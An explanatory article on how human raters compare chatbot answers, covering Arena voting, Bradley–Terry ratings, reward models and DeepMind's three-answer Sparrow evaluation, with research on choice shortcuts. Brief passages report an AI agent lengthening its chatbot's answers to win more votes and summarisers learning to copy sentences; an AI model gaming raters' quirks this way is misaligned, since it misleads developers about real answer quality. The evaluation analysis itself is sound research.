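# Three-way and pairwise comparisons in human evaluation of chatbot answers

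## How people compare chatbot answers

In human evaluation of chatbots, people called raters judge the chatbots' answers. Much of this evaluation uses pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt (a question or instruction) and picks the better one. A three-way comparison is the same task with three answers. In a K-way comparison, the general case, the rater picks from K answers or ranks them. Raters usually compare two answers, but DeepMind showed its raters three when evaluating Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that could support its answers with quotations from the web.

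Developers and researchers use raters' picks to rank models. They also use them to train new models, so a quirk in how raters choose can end up in the chatbots.

### From prompt to vote

People compare chatbot answers on Arena, a public website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced to researchers under its earlier name. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most influential leaderboard based on pairwise votes. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

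According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, a visitor types a prompt and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one, and the site then reveals their names. If the visitor continues the chat, the site draws two new models for the next answer. Votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

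Besides picking the better answer, Arena visitors can call a tie or mark both answers as unsatisfactory, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), which draws on 135,634 Arena votes from 2025. Since March 2026, the site has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into surprise battles. In these, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, visitors can only pick one of the answers or skip the vote.

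In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then invited visitors at a conference and online to compare the chatbots blind. They collected 1,685 votes in ordinary comparisons and discarded doubtful ones, such as those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. In the 1,291 votes that remained, voters chose a winner 1,003 times, a tie 159 times and "both are bad" 129 times. The organisers also slipped in comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks, so most were evidently reading at least a little.

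The result is a preference rate, the share of comparisons in which raters choose a given model's answer. In a later round, Huang and colleagues compared the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra had trained with NVIDIA's own version of the same model. The first is the evaluated model, whose quality the comparison should measure. NVIDIA's is the reference model (or baseline), a fixed model whose answers appear beside those of the evaluated model. The evaluated model won 18 of 65 comparisons, the reference model won 39, and 8 had no winner.

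The preference rate is 18/65, or 28%. Dropping the undecided battles raises it to 18/57, or 32%, and counting each one as half a win for each side raises it to 34%. Huang and colleagues use the half-win rule in their ratings. The choice of rule matters most for models of similar quality, because they tie most often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports this pattern in Chatbot Arena votes and warns that discarding ties makes close models look easier to tell apart than they are.

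### Why compare at all

An alternative to comparing answers is absolute rating, where a rater scores one answer by itself on a fixed scale, such as one to five. People use such scales badly, although absolute rating is simpler to run and seems to provide more information.

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa customers and a chatbot that had won Amazon's chatbot competition. Customers rated each conversation from one to five at the end, and 44% gave a five. An expert who reviewed 50 of these top-rated conversations scored 27 of them at four or below. Earlier work at Amazon, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that users would give several conversations the same score but have a clear order of preference among them when asked, so the scores missed some of their preferences.

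Raters can judge which of two answers is better without keeping a consistent standard for what a score of "four" means. Two experienced researchers who compared 400 pairs of these conversations agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the customers' scores for two conversations differed by one point, the researchers ranked the pair in the opposite order 45% of the time, which is close to chance. When the scores differed by four points, this fell to 16%. Some of the disagreement surely comes from who was judging, because the researchers were trained and the customers had no training or incentive, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

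Scores are also hard to compare across studies. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) point out in *ACUTE-EVAL* that raters differ in how harsh they are and how much of the scale they use, and that the first systems a rater sees affect the scores they give later ones. A 3.8 from one group of raters may therefore be no better than a 3.5 from another, so researchers have to collect new scores for the old models every time they test a new one.

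The most serious drawback of comparison is that it doesn't show how good either answer is. People may prefer A to B when both are excellent or when both are useless, which is why forms include a "both are bad" button. Even a tie is ambiguous, since Arena notes that it can mean two strong answers or two weak ones. A single vote also doesn't record how much better the winner was, so NVIDIA's comparison tool lets annotators "strongly prefer" an answer as well as merely prefer it.

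A rater can prefer a fluent answer that is false, and the vote won't show that it is false. Arena began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as by preference in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. Comparing single answers also misses faults that only appear over a longer conversation, such as a chatbot repeating itself. For this reason, Li and colleagues proposed comparing whole conversations.

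### From votes to strengths

A preference rate depends on the opponent. Beating a weak model 70% of the time may be less impressive than beating a strong one 50% of the time, and on a site with many models each one meets a different mix. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each option a positive number, its strength, and predicts choices from the ratio of strengths:

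$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Software then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The extension to K options puts the sum of all the strengths in the denominator:

$$P(A) = \frac{s_A}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K}$$

Suppose A has strength 3, B has strength 1 and C has strength 2.

| Answer | Strength | Chosen when raters see A and B | Chosen when raters see all three |
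|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/6 = 50% |
| B | 1 | 1/4 = 25% | 1/6 = 17% |
| C | 2 | not shown | 2/6 = 33% |

A's preference rate drops from 75% to 50% although A hasn't got any worse. Its odds against B stay at three to one in both columns because the K-way formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. People sometimes violate this assumption when they choose.

The predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so multiplying every strength by ten changes none of them. The strengths therefore don't measure how good a model is in absolute terms. Leaderboards usually show strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one used to rate chess players. On the scale that Huang and colleagues use, a gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes between the two, which corresponds to a strength ratio of about 1.8.

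The formula is attractive because it predicts results for pairs of models that raters have never compared. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and C's odds against B are 2 to 1, then A should beat C in 60% of comparisons. This is a strong assumption, and Bakshi and colleagues tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. It held up well for unrelated models and less well for closely related ones. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. In their explanation, two near-copies differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently than its general appeal would suggest. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the plain formula is adequate for ranking, but its exact odds for closely related models are somewhat suspect.

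When answers are equally strong, each should be preferred at the chance level, the rate expected if raters choose at random. This is 1/2 with two answers and 1/3 with three. Li and colleagues checked the two-answer rate by putting the same model on both sides of the screen, and all three of their tests came out close to 50–50. A preference rate of 45% is therefore below chance with two answers but above chance with three, so rates from the two designs can't be compared without accounting for this difference.

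The fractions 1/2 and 1/3 also apply only if the rater must pick a winner. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' study, raters named no winner in about 22% of the accepted votes. At that rate, two equally good models would each win about 39% of all votes.

### Reward models

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on recorded comparisons, adjusting it so that the answer people chose in each pair gets a higher number than the one they rejected. According to Bakshi and colleagues, most reward models for chatbots use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which each number is the logarithm of an answer's strength. If the numbers for two answers differ by about 1.1, the formula predicts that 75% of raters would choose the answer with the higher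 number, the same three-to-one odds as in the table.

A reward model can stand in for human raters and score more answers than any group of people could. In the usual training method, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Arena also uses a reward model for ranking. Its AutoEval system, live since July 2026, generates artificial votes on new models until there are enough human votes. Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models that appeared later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes.

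That is a good result if the aim is to predict votes. It also means that the program has learned whatever affects votes, including things that have little to do with the quality of an answer. Huang and colleagues saw how votes can change a model when they gave each of their AI agents the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. The agent that gained most had started with a chatbot whose median answer was 61 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Afterwards the median was 508. The chatbot's rating rose even after a statistical adjustment for length, so the extra text can't explain all of the gain, but the agent clearly responded to the feedback by making the answers longer.

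### Evidence shown with answers

Chatbots that can search the web give raters sources to look at as well as an answer. When a prompt seems to need outside information, the model writes a search query. Ordinary software sends the query to a search engine, fetches pages or extracts from them, and adds this text to the model's input next to the prompt. The model writes its answer from this combined input, and the interface shows some indication of where the material came from, which may be a link, a numbered citation or a passage quoted below the answer. Below, "evidence" means any such quotation, link or citation.

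A chatbot's search can return a poor page. Even when the page is good, the model can misread it or cite it for a sentence it does not support. To check for these errors, a rater has to open the source and read it, which takes far longer than noticing that the answer cites one.

Arena ranks answers that use web search on a separate leaderboard. Huang and colleagues followed its example and left web-search battles out of their ratings, because answers with search results and citations differ in style from ordinary chat. This left only 795 of their 1,291 accepted first-round votes.

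Researchers have good reason to worry about such visible differences, because two others are known to sway votes. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears on the screen. Arena reported in May 2026 that voters in its surprise battles tended to favour the model on the left. Length bias is a preference for the longer answer. Longer answers won 72% of the decisive votes in Huang and colleagues' first round, although some of them were presumably also more helpful.

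Shuffling the answers spreads position bias evenly over the models, and an analyst can control for length by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula as a separate term. Evidence is harder to handle because it may be a real merit of the answer, depending on what the source contains.

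## The Sparrow evaluation and its reason for using three answers

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) argued for using three answers in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper that introduced Sparrow. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), which announced the work that September, describes Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept.

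DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on human judgements to answer factual questions and follow-ups. When Sparrow searched Google, the rater saw its answer next to the title of one of the resulting pages and a passage of up to 500 characters from that page. In many of the published examples the passage is longer than the answer, so a rater could hardly overlook it.

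The strongest version of Sparrow wrote eight candidate answers to each message, four without searching and four based on search results. One reward model estimated how much raters would like each candidate, and another estimated how likely it was to break DeepMind's rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Sparrow then showed the user the candidate with the best combined score. Whether the user saw a citation therefore depended partly on what earlier raters had chosen. If those raters had picked answers just for having evidence, Sparrow would probably have cited sources for everything, including small talk.

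### Three answers on the screen

To evaluate a version of Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues compared its answer with those of two reference models. Both were Chinchilla without Sparrow's extra training, guided only by a written prompt with examples of good conversation. One had to search before every answer, the other could never search, and the evaluated model could do either. Raters therefore always saw either two answers with evidence and one without, or one with and two without, depending on whether the evaluated model searched.

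Each conversation began with one of 200 test messages. Half were questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and half came from conversations in which people were told to ask Sparrow factual questions. The rater picked the best answer, and the conversation continued from that answer. The raters were paid native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. They practised on examples first, and the researchers used data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

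Glaese and colleagues explain that they used three answers because raters comparing only two might "default to preferring the option with or without evidence without careful evaluation".

This could spoil a pairwise test of Sparrow. Suppose the only reference model is the one that never searches. Whenever Sparrow searches, its answer is the only one with a quotation, and a rater who likes quotations can pick it without reading further. If the only reference model is the one that always searches, the same problem arises when Sparrow doesn't search. When raters see answers from both reference models, one of them always matches Sparrow's in having or lacking evidence, so this difference alone can't single out Sparrow's answer.

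The main result is the three-way preference rate, which is how often raters picked the evaluated model over both reference models. Raters choosing at random would pick it one time in three. Glaese and colleagues show the rates in charts but don't give the numbers in the text. They report that the best version of Sparrow was the one trained by reinforcement learning (the usual way of training a chatbot with a reward model) and choosing among eight candidate answers. Picking the best of several candidates also raised the rate for every type of model they tried. The error bars in the charts are 68% intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals, so small gaps between versions are weak evidence that one is better.

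Excluding ties, two raters who saw the same three answers agreed on the best one 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for random choice. Glaese and colleagues call the 67% rate fairly low. We can't infer much from it about default choices, because agreement would tend to be higher if all raters favoured evidence and lower if some favoured it and others disliked it.

### Pairs where evidence could not decide

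Glaese and colleagues used pairwise comparisons when both answers had evidence or neither did. They took one such design from GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered single questions and supported each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, six months before the Sparrow paper, and several researchers worked on both.

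GopherCite's raters saw two answers, each with its own quotation. They judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, then picked the better answer or called a tie. When comparing GopherCite's answers with human ones, Menick and colleagues tried to keep the evidence from making GopherCite's answers look different. They used only top-rated Reddit answers that contained a link, and they merged GopherCite's answer and quotation into one block of text so that it looked more like a Reddit post.

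Raters preferred GopherCite's answer to the Reddit one 42.9% of the time, with ties counting as half. Menick and colleagues say raters often chose based on an answer's structure rather than its content. One rater found it hard to choose when two answers gave much the same information in different words. Matching the evidence removes one superficial reason to prefer an answer, but raters can still find others.

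To compare Sparrow with GopherCite, Glaese and colleagues reused GopherCite's rating screen and its 121 test questions from ELI5. They made Sparrow search every time, so both answers always came with evidence. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, with a 90% confidence interval from 56% to 70%. They judged 54% of Sparrow's answers both plausible and supported, against 59% of GopherCite's, a gap well within the margin of error. The preference for Sparrow was therefore not due to the presence of evidence, and apparently not to its quality, but the paper doesn't identify the cause.

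Glaese and colleagues also ran tests with evidence switched off, in which they measured how often raters preferred versions of Sparrow to the prompted Chinchilla. Two answers were enough for these comparisons because raters saw no citations. Training only on raters' preferences greatly raised the preference rate, but the resulting model also broke DeepMind's rules more often. Adding the rules and hostile conversations to the training reduced the violations, and raters still clearly preferred the trained model to Chinchilla.

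### What raters judged before choosing

In the main evaluation, raters had to answer several questions before they could pick a winner. They first saw only the conversation so far, and said whether the AI should search the internet to support its next answer. Then they judged each proposed answer by itself:

| Type of answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| With evidence | Is it plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true? Does the quotation convince you that the answer is true? |
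| Without evidence | Is it plausible? Could quoting facts from the internet support it? |

Raters could answer yes, no or not sure. They then chose the best answer, and could also mark all the answers as high quality or all as low quality.

DeepMind used these questions to get its most widely quoted result, that Sparrow's answers were plausible and supported 78% of the time. The figure covers the 220 factual turns on which Sparrow showed evidence. Glaese and colleagues report a margin of 2.8 percentage points as a 90% interval, but their formula gives about 4.6 points.

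DeepMind said in its announcement that Sparrow gives a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78% of the time when someone asks a factual question. This is generous, because Sparrow showed evidence on only 84% of the turns where raters thought it necessary. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 66% of those turns got a plausible answer with supporting evidence.

Raters found 61% of the answers that the always-searching reference model gave to factual messages both plausible and supported by the quoted evidence. A rater who picked answers simply for having evidence would have accepted many of the rest.

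An answer can be false even when a quotation supports it. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, Sparrow answered that they burn the houses down, and it quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotation supports the answer, but it describes events in a fictional world.

A rater short of time could still reasonably take a citation as a weak sign of accuracy, which is partly why default choices are hard to separate from sensible ones. Some of the researchers checked the facts in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted Chinchilla that never searched. They rated 82% of Sparrow's factual answers true or mostly true, against 63% of Chinchilla's. Some of this gap may come from Sparrow's extra training, and the raters had chosen fairly ordinary questions.

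Across 631 judgements, Sparrow also agreed with raters about 90% of the time on whether an answer needed evidence. The researchers added 100 conversational questions to the test because the original messages were mostly factual. In 7% of cases, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. In about half of those cases, the raters decided after reading Sparrow's answer that evidence wouldn't have helped.

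The 90% figure gives some indication of how raters chose, because Sparrow learned when to show evidence from their choices between answers. If they had nearly always picked the answer with evidence, the reward model would presumably have favoured evidence for small talk too. So a habit of always choosing evidence, or always avoiding it, probably wasn't widespread in the training data. A subtler habit could have produced the same result, such as picking any answer with evidence when the question was factual and any answer without it otherwise. Raters had also just said whether the AI should search, which may have nudged them to choose accordingly.

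### An untested reason

Glaese and colleagues never tested whether raters make default choices when they see two answers, or whether a third answer stops them. The appendix on human ratings covers the tutorials, comprehension checks, rater agreement and rating screen, but doesn't compare ratings of two answers with ratings of three. The reason for the third answer is a plausible design judgement that the paper doesn't support with data.

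A direct test would be to show some raters an answer from Sparrow beside one reference answer, and other raters the same two answers plus a third. If default choices were common in pairs, the odds of raters choosing one of the original two over the other should change when the third is added. To check whether the third answer also made raters more careful, researchers could plant answers whose quotations plainly fail to support them and count how often raters pick these.

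The researchers might have found a hint in their training set, which included comparisons of two, three and four answers where answers could come with evidence. They could have counted how often raters chose an answer with evidence in each group, allowing for how many such answers were on the screen. The paper doesn't report these counts, which would have been a rough check at best because the groups may have differed in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers.

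The questions raters answered before voting make it even harder to tell whether the third answer helped. Raters who have just said whether a quotation convinces them have already done much of the thinking they would skip if they chose by default. If they weighed the evidence carefully in this study, the questions might be the main reason, and those questions would work just as well with two answers on the screen.

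### Four answers for training

For training, Glaese and colleagues mostly showed raters four answers, two with evidence and two without. They chose this number for a different reason, which was to learn from each choice about the quality of the answer, the search query behind it and whether to show evidence at all. Such data should also record a rater's preference for evidence, provided that the preference depends on the question and the quotation.

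The full set of comparisons behind Sparrow's preference reward models was mixed:

| Answers shown | Evidence | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 6,094 |
| 2 | Optional | 5,083 |
| 3 | Optional | 6,034 |
| 4 | Optional | 32,405 |
| 5 | Optional | 245 |
| 2, from the GopherCite project | Both answers | 23,412 |

Excluding the GopherCite data, four-answer comparisons make up 65% of the total. Another 10% are pairs in which evidence was optional, so one answer could have it and the other not. The three-way evaluation was meant to avoid this situation, and Glaese and colleagues don't say whether they treated these votes with extra caution.

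The task of choosing the best of four answers goes back at least to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI, who used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to train models to continue stories and summarise articles. They used four answers because a rater has to read the prompt before judging anything, and offering four gets more comparisons from each reading. The task was hard even for the researchers, who agreed on the best answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

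The results from Ziegler and colleagues are a reason not to expect too much from extra answers. Their summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the article. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to make sure that a summary was accurate, which would have rewarded models for copying. Copying is also an easy way to avoid errors. If they are right about the raters, having four summaries to compare didn't guarantee careful reading, although this was a different shortcut and several of the four could have passed the same check.

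### From a choice to a reward

Sparrow's preference reward model used the same formula as Ziegler and colleagues' to learn from these choices. The formula gives a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. With the minus sign that this requires, the loss for one comparison is:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $i$, and $b$ is the answer that the rater chose. Each $e^{r_i}$ is the strength of answer $i$, so the fraction is the K-way Bradley–Terry probability that the rater would choose $b$. The loss is close to zero when the reward model gave the chosen answer a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls.

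Although the formula can handle any number of answers, Glaese and colleagues split the larger comparisons into pairs, matching the chosen answer with each answer it beat. A choice among four therefore produced three pairs. This is harmless if the independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, meaning that the other answers on the screen don't affect the odds between any two. If they do, the pairs will reflect that effect, and the reward model cannot correct for it because each pair omits the other answers.

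Sparrow's developers added a distractor to each pair. This was an answer taken at random from another conversation, and raters did not see it in that comparison. It was meant to teach the reward model to give low scores to off-topic answers, which raters might rarely see if all the real candidates were at least relevant.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 1, the rejected answer 0 and the distractor −2. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then 71%, and the loss is 0.35. If the distractor also scored 1, perhaps because it was fluent and had a quotation attached, the probability would fall to 42% and the loss would rise to 0.86. Training would then lower the distractor's score. The distractor is a third option only in the loss calculation, so it doesn't affect how a rater looks at the real answers.

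Raters could also mark every answer as bad. In that case, Glaese and colleagues calculated the loss as if there were another "phantom" option with a fixed score of 0. The aim was to push the scores of the bad answers below zero, which means treating the phantom as the winner:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

The 1 is the phantom's strength, since its score is 0 and $e^0 = 1$. If two bad answers both score 0, the phantom has a one-in-three chance of winning and the loss is 1.10. If both score −2, its chance rises to 79% and the loss drops to 0.24.

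This only makes sense if zero has a fixed meaning, and the basic formula doesn't give it one, because only the ratios between strengths matter. Glaese and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero, so that zero stands for an average answer. The phantom option then lets the reward model learn that even the best of several answers may be poor. "Poor" here means worse than average for the training data, so the standard is not fully absolute.

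In some rounds of data collection, raters could also declare a tie. The reward model still learned from ties, because its target was then an equal probability for every answer. With two answers, this is 50% each, and the loss is lowest when the model gives both the same score.

The reward model was trained to predict both which answer the rater would pick and whether raters had judged an answer with evidence plausible and supported. The second task pushed the model to distinguish good quotations from bad ones, even where the raters' picks did not reflect the difference.

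Glaese and colleagues also trained a separate preference reward model only on answers without evidence. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's answers earned rewards from both preference models and the rule model. The separate model can't have learned to reward citations from raters' votes, because its training data contained no citations. Glaese and colleagues found that two preference models worked better than one, and hoped that a single model would be enough with more data.

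## Why the presence of evidence can settle a choice between two answers

Suppose a rater sees two answers to the question "When did someone first walk in space?" One gives 1961 and quotes an encyclopedia page about Yuri Gagarin, who orbited the Earth that April. The other correctly gives March 1965 and names Alexei Leonov, but cites nothing. The quotation is true, but it doesn't support the first answer because Gagarin stayed inside his spacecraft while in orbit.

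A rater who knows the history of spaceflight can vote in seconds. Anyone else has to read both answers, notice that they disagree, work out that the quotation describes a different event, and look up the date. This might take a few minutes, and the rater may have dozens more pairs to judge.

Raters can see at a glance when only one of two answers has a quotation, since a block of quoted text contrasts strongly with an answer that lacks one. According to *Salience*, a review by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021), things that contrast with their surroundings attract attention automatically and can distract people from features that matter more to their decision.

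When exactly one of two answers has evidence, a rater can always choose between them with the rule "pick the one with a source" or the rule "pick the one without". A rater in a hurry can therefore vote for 1961 without considering anything else. The quotation would do less harm if the rater still had to choose between answers after noticing it.

A few such votes can change who wins. Let $q$ be the share of careful raters who prefer model A, $d_+$ the share of all votes that go to evidence by default, and $d_-$ the share that go against it by default. If only A's answers have evidence, its preference rate is:

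$$P(A) = d_+ + (1 - d_+ - d_-)\,q$$

If careful raters prefer model A's answers 40% of the time, but 30% of all votes go to A by default because only its answers include evidence, A wins 30% + 0.7 × 40% = 58% of the votes despite being the worse model.

The Sparrow evaluation did not settle whether raters behave like this. Psychologists have studied similar shortcuts since the 1970s, but in choices between things like baseball players, gifts and dictionaries. Some of their findings apply to chatbot answers better than others do.

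### When two answers seem equally good

Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, found that people don't choose at random between options they value equally. He had 101 students fill in a missing number to make the two options in each pair equally attractive. For example, one gift might be $10 in cash plus $32 in coupons, and the other $20 in cash plus an amount in coupons that the student filled in. Later the student had to choose between the two gifts.

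Across ten kinds of choice, students picked the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. A week later, 80% of the students made the same choice again. The difference in importance didn't have to be large. When students divided 100 points between the price and the lifetime of a car tyre, the more important attribute got only 58 on average, but 79% of them chose the tyre that was better on it.

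Perhaps the students had matched the options badly. To avoid this problem, Slovic asked 11 colleagues to imagine two typists, one faster and one neater, and to assume that these advantages exactly cancelled out. Ten chose the neater typist. He then interviewed six more, of whom five chose the neater typist and one suggested tossing a coin. One of the five kept trying to avoid the dilemma by arguing that the neat typist wasn't really that slow and would probably be more imaginative.

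People give the more important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another, which psychologists call the prominence effect. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found it both in choices and in judgements of how strongly people preferred an option. It was weaker when people rated options on a scale, and weakest when they matched options or put a money value on them. If chatbot raters are similar, a "strongly prefer" button won't remove the effect, but scoring the answers might reduce it somewhat.

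The prominence effect doesn't easily explain why evidence would settle a choice. Most raters would presumably say that accuracy matters more than having a source, so the effect should push them towards the more accurate answer. But Slovic's students could see the numbers for both attributes, and a rater can't see accuracy. According to Evangelidis's *Preference Construction under Prominence*, people rely less on the most important attribute when its values seem unreliable, and a rater's impression of accuracy on an unfamiliar topic is very unreliable. Raters might then rely on a citation instead. The prominence effect is therefore a good reason to doubt that raters choose at random when they can't separate two answers, but it doesn't show that they choose based on evidence.

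### Reasons that are easy to give

Slovic proposed that people choose in ways they can easily explain and justify to themselves and others. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) developed this into a general account in which people facing a difficult choice look for or construct reasons to resolve the conflict and justify what they pick. Simonson had earlier used the idea to explain why adding a clearly inferior option can shift choices towards a better one.

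"It gives a source" is about the easiest reason a rater could offer for preferring one answer. It is short and plainly true, and the rater can say it without knowing anything about spaceflight. A rater who said "It's more accurate" might be asked how they know.

This account fits the case of evidence better than the prominence effect does, because a reason can be easy to defend without being important. It also suggests that default choices might be more common among paid raters whose work is reviewed than among anonymous visitors to a website. That is a guess, and Slovic's 11 colleagues favoured the neater typist even though they didn't know he would ask them to explain their choice.

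Raters can also easily justify choosing the answer without a quotation by saying that it's simpler and gets to the point. Unless researchers can say in advance which reason will matter more to raters, almost any vote will seem to confirm the theory.

### Side by side or alone

Some attributes influence people more when they see two options together than when they see one alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, the average offer was higher for the dictionary in good condition. The difference among students who saw only one could have been due to chance, but the overall reversal was much too large for that.

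Hsee's explanation is that anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they see one with 20,000. He tested this by asking 202 students to price CD players that differed in capacity and in a technical measure of sound distortion. When he told them only that lower distortion was better, they favoured the clearer player if they saw both together and the one with more capacity if they saw each alone. When he also told them the range of distortion on the market, they favoured the clearer player both ways. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later used the same explanation for reversals in many other studies.

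For chatbots, this seems to count against the worry about pairs. A citation, like the torn cover, is easy to notice in a single answer, while the answer's quality, like the number of entries, is hard to judge in isolation. Showing two answers together should then make quality matter more and the citation matter less. This argument has some merit, because a rater who sees only 1961 may never suspect an error, but seeing 1965 next to it shows that at least one answer is wrong.

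Hsee's students could tell at a glance that 20,000 entries is more than 10,000, but seeing two dates side by side doesn't show raters which is correct. Raters may also not notice a missing source until they see another answer that has one, in which case comparison would make evidence matter more. Hsee's theory allows for either outcome, because the effect depends on which attribute is harder to judge alone. Researchers would need to measure that for citations.

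Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) reported a less reassuring result for pairs in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*. They asked people to compare the likely college grades of two students. Both students had a score on one shared measure, such as English skills, and each had a second score on a measure the other lacked. People gave more weight to the shared measure, apparently because two scores of the same kind are easier to compare. Cautioning them against this didn't reduce the effect.

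A rater can directly compare two chatbot answers on whether each has a source. If only one does, the rater can judge how well the source supports the claim only for that answer. Raters might therefore give too much weight to the presence of a quotation and too little to what it says, even if they are told to read quotations carefully. This pattern would lead someone to vote for 1961, though it's a stretch to go from test scores to citations.

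### Saving effort

None of these accounts depends on raters being lazy, though laziness would make things worse. As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference*, Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often aim for a satisfactory result instead of the best one. Survey researchers use Simon's term "satisficing" to describe respondents giving an acceptable answer to avoid the work of finding the most accurate one.

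In the weak form of satisficing, respondents still interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgement and choose a response, but do each step less carefully. In the strong form, they skip the search and the judgement. They may agree with any statement they are given, say "don't know", or give a whole list of items the same score. A rater who skims the Gagarin quotation, sees "1961" and "space", and votes for that answer is satisficing weakly. Voting as soon as the quotation appears is strong satisficing, and only this second vote is a default choice.

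The theory of satisficing is probably the closest match to chatbot rating, which resembles a long questionnaire with unusually demanding questions. *Satisficing*, a methods report for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, describes how the burden of a survey interacts with the respondent's ability and motivation. This suggests that chatbot raters should make default choices more often on hard questions, late in a session and when they don't care about the topic. Researchers could check this using ordinary voting records with timestamps. But the theory doesn't predict which shortcut a tired rater will take, since picking the answer on the left or the longer one also saves effort.

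Paying raters more may not make their choices consistent. *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment in which gamblers at a Las Vegas casino compared an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips with a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79. Both bets also carried a chance of losing some chips. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but when asked for a selling price, they put the higher price on the 79-chip bet 88% of the time. Economists who doubted such results repeated the work with larger stakes and better incentives, and the inconsistency persisted. It disappeared in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent. Raters get plenty of repetition, but for many questions nobody tells them whether they chose well.

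### Voting against evidence

Sparrow's developers worried that raters might favor or avoid evidence by default. A rater might avoid it because a quotation can be longer than the answer above it and clutter the screen. The quotation may also be irrelevant, and after seeing several irrelevant ones, a rater might start voting against quotations without reading them. Evidence is usually out of place in small talk, such as when someone tells a chatbot about a nice weekend.

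A rater with this habit would choose Leonov in the spacewalk example and be right by luck. The vote would look the same as one from a rater who had checked the date.

The wording of the task might also affect whether evidence counts for or against an answer. Eldar Shafir proposed in 1993 that people look for good points when choosing an option and for bad points when rejecting one. People could then choose an option with many of both when asked to choose, and reject it when asked to reject. An answer with a long quotation is a plausible example, since it offers more to like and more to dislike. But Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues repeated Shafir's eight studies in *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), and only two gave his result. His proposal is therefore weak support for expecting "which is better?" and "which is worse?" to produce different defaults.

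Votes cast by default for the answer with evidence can offset votes cast by default against it, which makes both habits hard to see in the total. Suppose that each kind makes up 15% of votes, and that the remaining raters, who judge carefully, prefer model A 40% of the time. A's preference rate is then 15% + 0.7 × 40% = 43%. Model B wins, as it should, but the total doesn't show that 30% of votes ignored the quality of the answers. Those votes mainly pull the result towards 50%, which makes the models look more similar than they are.

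### When evidence deserves the vote

Now suppose that both answers correctly say 1965, and one quotes a page describing Leonov's spacewalk. A rater who reads the quotation has good reason to prefer that answer, because it lets the reader confirm the date without another search. Removing all influence of evidence from the votes would discard considered preferences like this one along with the default choices.

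A rater can cast the same vote from a considered preference or by default, but only the considered vote depends on the content of the evidence. If the quotation turned out to be about Gagarin, the careful rater would stop giving the answer credit for it, while the rater choosing by default wouldn't notice.

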